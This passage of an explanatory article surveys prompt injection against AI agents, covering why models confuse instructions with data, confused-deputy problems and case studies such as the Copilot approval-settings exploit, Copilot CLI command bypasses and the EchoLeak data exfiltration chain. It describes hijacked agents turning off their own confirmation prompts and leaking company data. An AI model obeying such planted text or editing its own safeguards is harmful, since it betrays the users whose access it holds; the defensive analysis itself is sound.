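# How prompt injection can lead an AI agent to take privileged actions or switch off its safeguards

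## How text that an AI agent reads can become an action

Prompt injection is an attack on software that uses a language model, in which an attacker gets the model to treat their text as instructions. A language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text. Developers direct it in ordinary language, for example by telling it to summarise whatever follows. Anyone else who can get text into the same input can try to direct it too.

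Prompt injection in a plain chatbot usually leads to a wrong or embarrassing answer. It is more serious in an agent, which is a language model connected to tools, because the model's output can send a message, edit a file or pay a refund. *LLM agents security duality* (2026), a survey of the field, describes this as a shift from incorrect text to incorrect actions.

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two forms of prompt injection by the attacker's relation to the victim. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user and types the instructions into the application. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim. The attacker plants instructions in a web page, an email or a bug report, and the victim's assistant reads them later. A single page containing such instructions can affect every user whose application retrieves it. Researchers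 have also hidden instructions in images and audio.

David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a harmless example of indirect prompt injection in the December 2025 article *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*. A recruiter uses a model to score each CV against the job's requirements. One candidate hides an instruction in their CV for the model to approve it. The model is supposed to assess this text as part of the CV, but it follows the instruction instead.

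### The name, and the comparison with SQL injection

The term "prompt injection" caught on in September 2022, and most accounts date it to that month. On 11 September Riley Goodside showed that GPT-3, then OpenAI's main language model, would abandon a translation task if the sentence it was meant to translate told it to write something else. The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2022) proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*. Willison (2025) later credited a Twitter user, @himbodhisattva, who had written of "a prompt-injection attack" on 13 May 2022. Preamble had privately reported the flaw to OpenAI on 3 May, according to the company's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3*.

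Both @himbodhisattva and Willison had in mind SQL injection, an attack on SQL, the language programs use to query databases. A carelessly written website pastes whatever a visitor types into the middle of a SQL command, so a visitor who enters a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command, and perhaps read or delete the whole database. Parameterised queries prevent this by sending the command and the visitor's text to the database engine separately, so that the engine never interprets the text as a command.

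Willison hoped that prompts could be parameterised in a similar way, with one slot for instructions and others for data. Four days later, in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection*, he wrote that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection (Willison, 2022). By April 2023 he had added a note to his first post calling parameterised prompts "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on then-current models.

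Prompt injection and SQL injection both exploit a failure to keep instructions apart from data. The comparison is misleading about the cure, though, because a database engine has a grammar that distinguishes instructions from data and a language model doesn't. David C calls the comparison dangerous because engineers who know SQL injection may assume that prompt injection also has a complete fix, and he thinks it may never have one. A database engine also handles the same input the same way every time, whereas a model may follow a planted instruction on one run and ignore it on the next, so a test in which the model ignores the instruction is weak evidence of safety.

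The harm from prompt injection varies enormously with the tools available to the model. Brodt and colleagues argue that damage from SQL injection is typically limited to the database, while an attacker who injects a prompt can use whatever the application can use. This somewhat overstates the difference, since SQL injection has at times let attackers run code as the database server.

Vendors and security organisations broadly agree that prompt injection is still unsolved. OpenAI conceded in December 2025 that the problem may never fully go away in AI browsers (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI says prompt injections … may never be fully ‘solved’*). In June 2026, Ariel Fogel of OWASP, which publishes widely used lists of software vulnerabilities, called it an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*).

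### Why a model cannot reliably separate instructions from data

Before a model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and joins them into one sequence. The sequence contains the developer's instructions, then the user's request, then the web page or email the user asked about. The model repeatedly predicts the next token from the whole sequence and adds it to the end. No separate component distinguishes commands from the material the model was asked to read.

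As its first step, a model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) points out that a standard model has only one embedding per token, so the word "forward" gets the same numbers in a user's command as in a stranger's email. The model has to infer from context whether it is reading an instruction or data, and it learns to do so only from examples in training. In earlier tests by Zverev and others, no model reliably separated the two, and neither careful prompt wording nor further training solved the problem.

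ASIDE tries to supply the missing label by changing the embeddings of tokens in data. A token with embedding *E* keeps it in an instruction, but in data its embedding becomes *RE*, where *R* is a fixed rotation that turns pairs of dimensions by 90 degrees. Instructions and data therefore have different embeddings from the first layer on. The researchers trained several models this way without any attacks in the training data. The average attack success rate (the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal) fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark of indirect injection and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. This suggests that the missing label is part of the cause, but not all of it. The models had only 7 to 13 billion parameters, and the method works only where the developer knows in advance which text is data.

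Commercial models do get another kind of label, called role tags, which mark whether a stretch of text comes from the developer, the user or a tool. Developers train the model to give each role a different authority, and the model should treat tool output as information, never as instructions. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) tested whether the tags determine how the model internally represents the source of text. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal activity, using passages that were identical except for their tags, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style didn't match its tag.

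The style of the text outweighed its tags when the researchers put ordinary user messages inside tool tags, where a command hidden in a web page would appear. Across four open models, the classifiers still gave these messages a 76% to 88% probability of being user text, and never more than a 20% probability of being tool output. To test whether this affected behaviour, the researchers planted one fixed request, to send out a private file, in web pages under 212 different framings and sampled 1,000 attempts. The attack's success rate rose from 2% where the request registered least as user text to 70% where it registered most.

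Current models do refuse many planted commands. In one of the same paper's tests, most of the models followed a plain planted command in 0% to 2% of trials. Ye and colleagues argue that the models have learned to recognise familiar attacks but still fail to recognise where text comes from, and they cite work in which human testers who kept adapting their attacks reached success rates near 100%. This explanation fits their measurements, but they probed only models of 20 to 120 billion parameters, and larger commercial models might differ. If the explanation holds more widely, training on known attacks will keep making injection harder without teaching models to recognise where text comes from.

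### From text to tool call

Suppose an office worker asks an email assistant to summarise a message from a supplier that she has not yet read. Two paragraphs of the message are about delivery dates, and a third contains a request for the reader to forward the contract files to an outside address.

1. The software around the model assembles the input. It contains the developer's instructions, the worker's request and a list of tools, with the information each one needs. This assistant can read messages, search files and send messages.
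2. The model produces a short piece of structured text that names the reading tool and the supplier's message. This is a tool call. The model itself has opened nothing. The software recognises the format, fetches the message and adds its contents to the sequence.
3. The supplier's third paragraph now sits in the same sequence as the worker's request. The model may write the summary and perhaps mention the odd request. Or it may produce further tool calls, one to find the contract files and one to send them, with the address from the email filled in.
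4. The software runs those calls just as it ran the first one, under the worker's account.

By the fourth step, a call to send three files to an address looks the same whether the idea came from the worker or the supplier.

For *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) read the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which handles payments. By default, all three controlled which tools an agent has, but none checked whether a particular call, with its particular values, was permitted. LangChain and LlamaIndex look up the tool by name and check at most the form of the arguments, so a well-formed account number passes no matter whose it is. In a demonstration with a mock shop, where a fixed output stood in for a hijacked model, LangChain's default path changed the shop's payout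 account to the attacker's.

The audit covers defaults, and a developer can add the missing check. Mellafe Zuvic was also presenting his own control that supplies it, but the finding is easy to verify from the code. In a product that keeps the defaults, an action effectively needs no authorisation beyond the model's output.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) uses two terms from older security engineering for what an attacker needs: a source, which is a way to influence the system, and a sink, which is a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context. Here the supplier's email is the source and the sending tool is the sink. Without a tool that sends anything out, the same email could spoil the summary but could not get the files to the supplier. Data theft requires private data, untrusted content and outside communication in one agent, a combination Willison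 (2025) calls the "lethal trifecta" in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. David C recommends planning on the assumption that an injection can, at worst, do whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

### Three things that go by the name of privilege escalation

In ordinary computer security, privilege escalation means that an attacker gains more access than they started with, as when someone with a guest account gets an administrator's powers. Writers on AI agents use the term for at least three different events, and a defence against one may not prevent another.

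Brodt and colleagues use "privilege escalation" to mean jailbreaking, which is getting a model to do something it was trained, or instructed by its developer, to refuse. It follows injection in their seven-stage account of an attack. They acknowledge that this departs from the traditional meaning. "Privilege" here means the model's willingness to use abilities it already has, and no user account gains any rights. For example, if the email assistant has been trained to refuse to send passwords to strangers, a message that gets it to send one anyway counts as privilege escalation.

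Misuse of authority that the agent already holds is a separate problem, known as the confused deputy problem. The name comes from Hardy's 1988 paper *The Confused Deputy*, which tells a nearly true story about a compiler, a program that translates code, at a company that sold time on shared computers. The compiler had permission to write in its own directory so that it could store usage statistics there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to overwrite that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed the write and the billing records were lost.

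Hardy concluded that the compiler ran "with authority stemming from two sources", its own and the user's, and had no way to specify which one it was using for a given write. The email assistant is in a similar position. It has the worker's authority and is acting on the supplier's request, but nothing in the tool call links that authority to that request. MITRE's *AI Agent Tool Invocation*, an entry in a public catalogue of attack techniques, describes the result as increased privileges for the adversary. That is fair from the attacker's side, although the agent's permissions have not changed.

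Definitions of the confused deputy differ. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) limits the term to cases where the agent has access to a resource that the user lacks. Its example is an employee who asks for everyone's salaries from a personnel database that the employee cannot read. The email case would not count under that definition, because the worker is allowed to forward her own files. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) defines the term more widely, as cases where the agent is authorised but its authority is used in an unintended way. The wider definition suits indirect injection better, because the person who lacks authority is whoever wrote the email.

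This kind of misuse needs no jailbreak, because the attacker does not have to talk the model into anything it would normally consider forbidden. Refusal training mostly teaches a model to decline certain kinds of action. Forwarding a contract is not one of them, since it is part of the assistant's daily work. It is wrong in this case because of who asked, which a model cannot reliably tell. Brodt and colleagues accept within their own scheme that injection alone may be enough if the planted instructions call only for what the model would do anyway. The attacker still has to get the model to follow the request, and training can stop some of these attacks. OpenAI knows of attacks on ChatGPT that aimed to pass a user's secrets to a third party, and in most of them safety training led the model to refuse.

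The traditional meaning still applies in the remaining case, where the attack produces access that neither the attacker nor the agent had at the start. Suppose the assistant can read a worker's mail but cannot open the company's file store, and a colleague once emailed the worker a token, a secret string that gives its holder access to that store. If a planted request leads the assistant to find and use the token, the assistant gains access to the file store. An agent can also gain new access by changing its own settings to remove a restriction.

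*Delegation Without Trust* has a category similar to this one, for attacks in which planted text leads an agent to gain or use permissions that its task does not require. But using a permission that the agent already had and did not need for the task belongs in the confused deputy category. The two problems need different defenses. Removing unneeded tools takes away spare permissions, while preventing an agent from gaining new ones requires protecting tokens and settings from it. A single attack can do several of these things in a row.

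### Which safeguards depend on the model's judgement

A safeguard is anything meant to stop a harmful action. Five kinds are common in agents, and the most useful thing to know about each is what decides whether to block an action.

| Safeguard | What it does | What makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Teaches the model to decline harmful or suspicious requests | The model |
| Input filter | Screens text before the model reads it | Often another model; sometimes a list of known phrases |
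| Approval prompt | Holds an action until the user consents | The user, if software outside the model triggers the prompt |
| Sandbox | Restricts the files, programs and network addresses within reach | Software outside the model |
| Permission limit | Withholds tools, accounts or particular values | Software outside the model, or the service that receives the call |

Refusal training and most input filters rely on guessing what a piece of text means. Lists of forbidden phrases don't, but David C warns against relying on them because an attacker can keep rewording a request. Filters that use a model handle rewording better. But according to OpenAI, filters usually miss the most effective real attacks, which have come to resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people with plausible lies. To catch one, a filter has to detect a lie, often without the context that would expose it. In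 2025, outside researchers reported an attack of this kind that read like a routine message about staff changes and worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing.

Software can enforce the pause for an approval prompt, but a person decides whether to approve the action based on what the prompt shows. If the prompt for sending a message leaves out the address and attachments, the office worker has little basis for deciding. The safeguard also still depends on the model if the model decides which actions are risky enough to need approval. ChatGPT's Safe Url mechanism is meant to detect when information from a conversation is about to go to a third party. It then either shows the user that information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer.

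Sandboxes and permission limits work the same way whatever the model outputs, and David C urges designers to focus more on these safeguards than on keeping malicious text away from the model. However, tight limits also block useful work, and loose limits still allow harmful actions. For example, an assistant allowed to email anyone can email the attacker.

The agent must also be unable to change its own safeguards. Mellafe Zuvic takes a strict view of this requirement, under which no part of the policy may come from a model's output, directly or indirectly, at any stage, including when someone first writes it. A sandbox fails this requirement if the agent can change its boundaries, and so does an approval prompt if the agent can edit the file that turns it on or off.

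## GitHub Copilot and the approval prompts it could turn off

In mid-2025, the AI agent in GitHub Copilot could edit a file that controlled its own approval prompts. Copilot is a coding assistant from GitHub, a Microsoft company that hosts software projects. Many developers use it inside Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's free code editor. In agent mode, Copilot reads and edits files, runs commands and fetches web pages until it considers the task finished.

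A command can do almost anything the developer could do on the computer, so VS Code normally asked for consent before the agent ran one. It let the agent edit files in the open project without asking, which seems a sensible compromise, since few people would use a coding assistant that needed permission for every change. But a project folder also holds editor settings, including one that switched off all confirmations, so the agent could turn off the approval prompts without the developer's consent.

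### How a file edit removed the human check

Security researcher Johann Rehberger found the problem by looking for editor features that depend on files inside the project. His post *GitHub Copilot*, on the blog Embrace The Red, describes the attack. The attacker plants instructions in a source file, web page or bug report that the developer then asks Copilot about. The model follows them and first edits the project's settings so that Copilot no longer asks for consent. This edit doesn't trigger a prompt because it only changes a file. VS Code applies the new setting immediately, and the agent can then run any command the attacker wants.

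The approval prompt was a strong safeguard in one respect, because software outside the model enforced it and planted text could not directly make that software approve a command. However, the agent had permission to edit the file that controlled whether the prompt appeared. Once that setting was changed, the developer saw no prompt, so the attacker didn't need to make one misleading. This is privilege escalation in the traditional sense, because the agent started with permission to edit project files and ended with permission to run commands unsupervised.

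Rehberger's basic demonstration opened the calculator, a harmless program that researchers often use to prove they can run code. He also got Copilot to download malware and connect the machine to a server that could control it remotely. He argued that the flaw would allow a virus to spread, with a hijacked machine adding the planted instructions to other projects and developers passing them on. That is plausible, but he does not report releasing or observing such a virus.

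The attack worked on Windows, macOS and Linux. A version that hid the instructions in invisible characters worked several times but was much less reliable. Models often refused it, and VS Code usually displayed a warning about the characters.

### Disclosure and severity

Rehberger reported the flaw on 29 June 2025. Microsoft reproduced it and told him a few weeks later that it was already tracking the issue. The company released a fix with its monthly security updates on 12 August. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-53773 in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

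Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) credits Rehberger, as well as Markus Vervier of Persistent Security and Ari Marzuk, who each found the flaw independently. It rates the flaw's severity at 7.8 out of 10, which counts as high. The attack was simple and needed no existing account on the victim's machine, but the victim had to trigger the planted text by using the application. "Remote" in the title refers to the attacker's location, since the code runs on the developer's computer.

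In August 2025, Microsoft listed the flaw as not exploited and rated exploitation "less likely". The day after the fix, the US cybersecurity agency CISA also recorded no exploitation but rated the technical impact "total", according to the vulnerability database GCVE (2025). These assessments do not rule out later attacks on people who hadn't updated. In June 2026, the same database included a statistical forecast of about a 12% chance of exploitation within 30 days, higher than for roughly 94% of catalogued flaws. Still, the documented uses of this flaw are demonstrations by researchers.

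### GitHub's own tests

GitHub had also been testing agent mode, and GitHub Security Lab (2025) publicised the results on 25 August 2025. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes how company researcher Michael Stepankin tried to make Copilot Chat, the extension that provides agent mode, do something harmful without confirmation. He succeeded in several ways, each time by planting instructions in a GitHub issue, which is a bug report or discussion attached to a project.

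Two of Stepankin's attacks stole a token that gave access to the developer's GitHub account. Copilot could read local files without confirmation, including the one that held the token. He found two tools that could then send the token to an outside server, also without confirmation. One fetched web pages and skipped confirmation for trusted sites, but it checked addresses so loosely that a hostile one could pass as trusted. The other opened pages in a small built-in browser meant for testing websites on the developer's own machine, but it also loaded outside sites. GitHub and the VS Code team changed both tools to require confirmation before opening a new address.

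A third attack resembled Rehberger's. Stepankin had the agent edit a settings file that specifies how to start a helper program for extra tools. VS Code reloaded the file and launched the program now listed in it, which was again the calculator, before he could react. The editor showed him the change with buttons to keep or undo it, but the change was already saved to disk, so "keep" did nothing and "undo" came too late. GitHub identifies this automatic saving as the core issue, though it was deliberate, because the agent changes several files step by step.

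Better models would have helped only somewhat. Planted text could mislead GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, all leading models at the time. The models often ignored a plain instruction, so Stepankin had to use tricks similar to those in jailbreaks. Claude Sonnet 4 seemed the best trained to resist, but even it "can be reliably tricked". VS Code also configured the models to respond as consistently as possible to the same prompt, which is useful for programming but makes a successful attack easier to repeat.

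### What the fix covered

Rehberger considered the flaw fixed by the August updates. However, Microsoft's advisory lists only Visual Studio 2022 as affected, with a fix in version 17.14.12. Rehberger demonstrated the attack in VS Code, which is a separate program, so the advisory does not include what changed in VS Code.

By 25 August, according to GitHub, VS Code no longer let the agent edit files outside the open project. This change blocked Stepankin's third attack, which changed a file elsewhere on the computer. It would not by itself have blocked Rehberger's, because the settings file in his attack was inside the project. GitHub wrote that a confirmation step for sensitive files, including configuration files, was "coming soon" and already available in the test version of the editor.

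The step reached ordinary users on 11 September, a month after Microsoft's advisory. Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) describes a new default that makes the agent ask before editing common system folders, files outside the project and "dotfiles", whose names start with a dot and which often contain configuration. Microsoft had also noticed that many people switched off all confirmations without thinking through the consequences, and that some wrongly believed another feature required it. The same release added a prominent warning the first time a user switched them off, and it reset the setting for everyone who had already done so.

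The new confirmation for file edits still has gaps. Visual Studio Code's current guidance, *Secure development with AI in VS Code*, warns that the confirmation is not guaranteed to prevent commands or other tools from changing the same files. Modes that approve actions automatically can bypass it. An edit may also already be on disk when the user reviews and accepts it.

### Agents that can change their own configuration

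The underlying problem was that Copilot could edit its own restrictions. Rehberger had described the same pattern in Amp, another coding agent, a few days earlier, and he called it a fairly common design flaw. When Microsoft asked for more information, he pointed to other project files that Copilot could change, including those that define automatic tasks or connect new tools. He also noted that developers often use several agents on one project, and each agent's configuration may be in the shared folder. One hijacked agent could then loosen the restrictions on another.

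The Hacker News (2025) reported in December that Marzuk had found more than 30 related flaws in AI coding tools, 24 of which had received CVE numbers. Cursor, Roo Code and Zed all had flaws that involved planted instructions and editable settings. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had a similar problem, which Anthropic addressed with a security warning.

Some of these attacks worked without turning off approval prompts. An editor's settings can specify which program it uses for a routine job, such as checking code for errors. If an agent changes that setting to point to the attacker's program, the editor itself will run the program the next time it does the job, and a prompt that covers only the agent's commands won't appear. Protecting only the setting that controls approval is therefore not enough, because an attacker can get around the prompt through any setting that can start a program.

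The September protection did not end the problem in VS Code either. On 20 November 2025 Microsoft published CVE-2025-64660, another flaw in Copilot and VS Code. A week later, in a post reproduced by Intruder's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025), Marzuk wrote that he had bypassed CVE-2025-53773 and that the new entry was Microsoft's fix. The Hacker News attributes the first flaw to editor settings files and the second to workspace configuration files, which can also carry settings. This suggests a general weakness of lists of sensitive files, which protect only the files someone thought to include.

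Microsoft's assessment of the second flaw changed within days. CERT.hr's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025), from Croatia's national computer emergency team, preserves the first version, which describes a security feature bypass and scores it 5.7. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-64660* (2025), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, has the later version, which describes an attacker executing code and scores it 8.0. The later version also raises the rated harm to confidential data from none to high, which is more realistic if losing the safeguard lets an attacker run commands. STAR Labs' *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Code Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* reports that Microsoft listed the flaw as not exploited and again rated exploitation as less likely. VS Code 1.106.2 and later versions contain the fix.

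Cursor now has much the same rule as VS Code. Its agent can edit project files freely but must ask before changing configuration files. Its documentation also warns that edits, including those to ordinary code, save immediately, so a program that reloads automatically may run them before anyone reviews them.

### The dispute over the command-line tool

On 25 February 2026, GitHub (2026) announced the general release of Copilot CLI, a version of the agent that developers use in a terminal. The same day, the security company PromptArmor reported to GitHub that planted instructions could make the tool download and run malware without asking the user.

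Copilot CLI has a built-in list of commands that it treats as read-only and runs without asking. A second check is supposed to ask for consent before a command contacts an outside address. PromptArmor's *GitHub Copilot CLI Downloads and Executes Malware* explains that one command on the list could also start other programs. The software recognised the harmless outer command but missed the dangerous ones inside it, so it approved everything. The check on outside addresses also failed because it relied on recognising those inner commands. The attack didn't need to edit a file or turn off the prompts, because the software failed to identify which commands needed approval.

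In the demonstration, a developer downloads an open-source project and asks Copilot for help with it. The planted text is in the README, the file that introduces the project. PromptArmor had checked beforehand that the protections were active, and an ordinary attempt to contact a website triggered an approval prompt. The published flaw affected only macOS. PromptArmor wrote that it had found other flaws, on Windows and across operating systems, but withheld the details because GitHub hadn't fixed them.

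GitHub closed the report the next day. It had confirmed the findings but judged them "a known issue that does not present a significant security risk". It added that it might make the check stricter in future but had nothing to announce, and that the report was not eligible under its programme.

Both sides therefore agreed about what the tool did but disagreed about how much it mattered. GitHub's reply doesn't explain its reasoning in detail, but there is a case for its view. A developer has to start the agent in a folder of someone else's code, and the tool displays a warning when it opens a new folder. When Tenable, another security company, reported in *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* that a file's name could carry instructions to Copilot Chat, it was similarly told that users should rely on the editor's setting for untrusted projects. Microsoft's current VS Code documentation,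 *Manage approvals and permissions*, describes automatic approval of commands as "a best-effort convenience, not a security boundary". On this view, users shouldn't expect the check to stop a determined attacker, so getting past it is not a serious breach.

PromptArmor could reply that the product led users to expect more protection. The warning in a new folder says that Copilot may run code "with your permission", and GitHub's documentation stated that all outside addresses need approval by default. A user who read both would reasonably expect an approval prompt before the tool downloads a program from a stranger's server. PromptArmor sells monitoring of AI products and benefits from alarming findings, but GitHub had confirmed this one.

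### What GitHub changed afterwards

GitHub took a similar flaw more seriously. On 6 March 2026, eight days after closing PromptArmor's report, it published CVE-2026-29783, which concerns the same read-only check. *CVE-2026-29783 Detail*, in the US government's National Vulnerability Database (NVD), explains that an attacker could hide executable code in the arguments of apparently harmless commands, for example by planting instructions in a README file. GitHub scored the flaw's severity at 7.5, while GitLab's *CVE-2026-29783* (2026) lists 8.8 under an older version of the scoring system. Version 0.0.423 fixed the flaw.

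The advisory doesn't reverse GitHub's decision on PromptArmor's report, since it doesn't mention PromptArmor and the technique is different. But in both cases, text in a downloaded project leads to code running on the developer's machine without consent. PromptArmor has the better argument, because it is hard to see why the flaw in the advisory would be a high-severity vulnerability and the one PromptArmor reported would be no significant risk.

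GitHub continued to correct the tool's checks, which have to handle many cases to predict what a command will do before it runs. In May it published another high-severity flaw, which OSV's *GHSA-9ccr-r5hg-74gf* (2026) links to repositories nested inside other repositories. Release notes for *github/copilot-cli v1.0.60* add a prompt before commands that change certain variables affecting what other programs load or run. Releasebot's *Copilot CLI Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists a 26 November fix for a bug in which approving an outside server's tools could also approve Copilot's own shell commands if the server's name matched a built-in category.

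In June 2026, GitHub also introduced a public preview of sandboxes for Copilot, a safeguard that doesn't depend on this prediction (GitHub, 2026). Developers can turn on a sandbox for a session, and employers can enforce it across their staff's computers. On a developer's own machine, the sandbox covers shell commands but not every tool. It also allows outgoing network connections by default, so an attacker might still be able to send out any data that a sandboxed command can read.

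Without a sandbox, safety still depends largely on how commands are classified. According to VS Code's documentation, Copilot can run commands it considers read-only without a prompt, even if the user has set a rule requiring approval for them. With another option, called assisted permissions, a language model judges each tool call, and the user is asked only about those it doesn't approve. This reduces interruptions, but it makes the approval prompt depend on a model's judgement again, and Microsoft warns that the model can make mistakes.

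Another fix, on 26 November 2026, came closest to remedying the original problem. On macOS and Linux, Copilot CLI now keeps existing repository settings files read-only in writable Git worktrees (additional working copies of a project), for both sandboxed commands and the agent's own edits. A planted instruction can still lead the model to try to change those files, but the write will fail.

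## Microsoft 365 Copilot and a chain of filters that failed together

In June 2025 the security company Aim Security published EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot in which a single email from a stranger could lead the assistant to send out a company's internal data. Microsoft 365 Copilot works inside Word, Outlook, Teams and Microsoft's other office programs, and answers employees' questions using the company's own documents and messages. It is a different product from GitHub Copilot.

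Unlike the hijacked agent in VS Code, the assistant in EchoLeak gained no additional power. Microsoft had also put several safeguards between a hostile email and the outside world, and the attack got past all of them.

### How a stranger's email reached the model

When an employee asks Copilot a question, software searches the material the employee can open, including emails, files, internal websites and Teams chats. It adds the most relevant passages to the model's input alongside the question. Those passages may include a stranger's text, because anyone can email an employee, even though only employees can use Copilot.

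*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim exploited this. The researchers wrote an email that would seem relevant to many common workplace questions, so Copilot was likely to retrieve it. The email instructed the model to find the most sensitive information in its input and put it into a web address in the answer. When the employee's browser displayed the answer, it contacted that address, sending the information to the attacker.

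"Zero-click" means that the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, though they still had to use Copilot. *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked* (Goldman, 2025) describes Copilot as scanning emails in the background, but in Ravia's more technical account, it retrieves the email in response to a question. The attacker therefore had to wait for a suitable question and could steal only what was in the model's input, which could include the whole chat history and any files Copilot had retrieved.

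### What each safeguard assumed

The first safeguard was a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories. It was meant to catch planted instructions before they reached Copilot's main model, and it relied on those instructions looking different from ordinary mail. Aim's email read like a set of requests to the employee and never mentioned an AI, so the classifier let it through. Ravia partly blames a shortage of realistic attacks to train classifiers on. More examples would only partly help, because office email is full of instructions to people, and a filter that blocked all of them would block a lot of legitimate mail.

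Next, a filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. A link can carry stolen data because the server that receives a request can record the full address, including anything added to the end. The filter recognised only links written in the usual way. Copilot's answers could also contain links in other forms, which the chat window still made clickable.

At this point the attack still needed the user to click. Aim removed that requirement by using an image, which browsers load automatically. The filter also missed less common ways of writing image addresses.

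The browser then blocked the image. Microsoft had given Copilot's web page a content security policy, a list of the domains from which the browser may load images, and the attacker's domain was not on it. This safeguard worked only if requests to approved domains stayed there, but some Microsoft services on the list fetched content from other addresses on request. Aim first found one in SharePoint, Microsoft's system for internal websites, but using it required the employee to accept an invitation to the attacker's site. A service in Teams did not require this. The browser made a permitted request to Microsoft, and Microsoft's server passed the data on to the attacker.

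Copilot normally names the sources behind an answer, which might have alerted the employee, but the planted instructions could make it leave out the email. According to *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), the employee would have seen at most what looked like a broken link or image.

### Why the layers did not add up

Layers of defence help most when they fail for different reasons. If three filters each miss one attack in ten, and their misses are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets past all three. The calculation fails if an attacker can study each filter and keep changing the attack until it passes. Aim spent about three months learning how Copilot worked, and got past the filters one at a time.

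The filters also shared the weakness of relying on appearance. The classifier looked for text that resembled an attack, the link remover looked for strings that resembled links, and the browser checked whether a domain name was on a list. None checked whether company data was about to be sent out at an outsider's request.

In a July 2025 account of its defences, Microsoft (2025) distinguishes probabilistic safeguards, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail, and it prefers deterministic ones where possible. That preference is sensible, but two of the three filters in EchoLeak applied fixed rules, and both failed. The browser followed its list of allowed servers exactly, but the list covered only the first server to receive a request, and the data's safety depended on where the request ended up.

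Microsoft also writes that when someone reports a flaw, it fixes the specific problem and looks for variants. Finding variants is difficult when the rule depends on recognising a format, because an attacker needs only one form that the rule misses. Aim found several forms of link and image that the remover missed.

Reddy and Gujral propose several defences that would have worked at different points in the attack. Copilot could answer from internal sources by default and include outside emails only when the employee asks for them. A stricter list of sites the browser may contact, without services that forward requests, would have blocked the automatic leak. Requiring the employee's approval before contacting an outside address would also have blocked it, provided that software outside the model enforced the requirement. They based these proposals on public accounts of EchoLeak and did not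 reproduce the attack. Their table of defences marks the internal-sources default as failing against zero-click theft, but they write elsewhere that EchoLeak "fails by design" if Copilot never uses strangers' emails to answer questions about internal projects. The text is more convincing, since the model cannot follow instructions that never enter its input.

### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025) called EchoLeak another case of the lethal trifecta, in which one agent combines access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. His short commentary, *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, has the same title as the Aim report it discusses.

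The private data available to Copilot was everything the employee could open. The untrusted content was incoming email, which Copilot treated as possible source material even when it came from a stranger. Outside communication is the least obvious of the three, because Copilot had no tool for sending anything and, as Reddy and Gujral point out, could not send an email by itself. But it could write an answer that made the browser contact an outside server when displaying it. Someone who checked only Copilot's list of tools would have missed this route.

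Willison considers the ways to send stolen data out almost limitless, because any web request can carry data, including one that loads an image. His article on the trifecta links to 17 reports of this type of attack on AI products, the earliest from April 2023. Vendors promptly fixed almost all of the reported flaws, usually by blocking the route that let data out.

The ability to send data out is often the only one of the three capabilities that a vendor can easily remove. An assistant that could not read company files or incoming mail would be of little use for office work, but few employees need its answers to load images from unknown servers. However, each fix closes only the routes that someone has found, and a vendor cannot close routes that customers add by connecting tools from other companies. Willison advises people who combine tools themselves to avoid having all three capabilities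 at once. He distrusts products that promise to detect attacks, because catching 95% of them is "very much a failing grade" in web security. A later section covers designs that break the combination.

### An outsider's request, an employee's access

EchoLeak let the attacker obtain data they had no right to see, but neither Copilot nor the employee's account gained any permission. Copilot was a confused deputy, which means it used the employee's authority on the attacker's behalf, and it read only what the employee could already read. Reddy and Gujral nonetheless describe EchoLeak as "full privilege escalation across LLM trust boundaries".

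Aim proposed calling this an "LLM scope violation", meaning that untrusted text directs a model to trusted data without the user's consent. Ravia compares the email to a program with few rights that gets a more powerful program to open files for it. He argues that a narrow term helps people build narrow defences, as "stack overflow" did for one type of memory error. Aim was developing a product to detect scope violations, so it had a commercial interest in the category. Willison saw less novelty in EchoLeak and called it an extended variant of attacks already found in a dozen products. Both views are reasonable. The method of theft was familiar, but in most earlier demonstrations the user had to point the assistant at the hostile content or the attacker could steal only limited data.

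Since the attack used the employee's own access, limiting that access would have reduced the damage. Microsoft recommends labelling sensitive files and restricting which ones Copilot may use. These measures would not have blocked the route by which data left, and Ravia wrote that, as far as Aim knew, no administrator's setting could have prevented the attack. Adir Gruss, Aim's cofounder, put it a little differently, telling Cybersecurity Dive that Copilot's default configuration had left most organisations at risk.

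### Severity and repair

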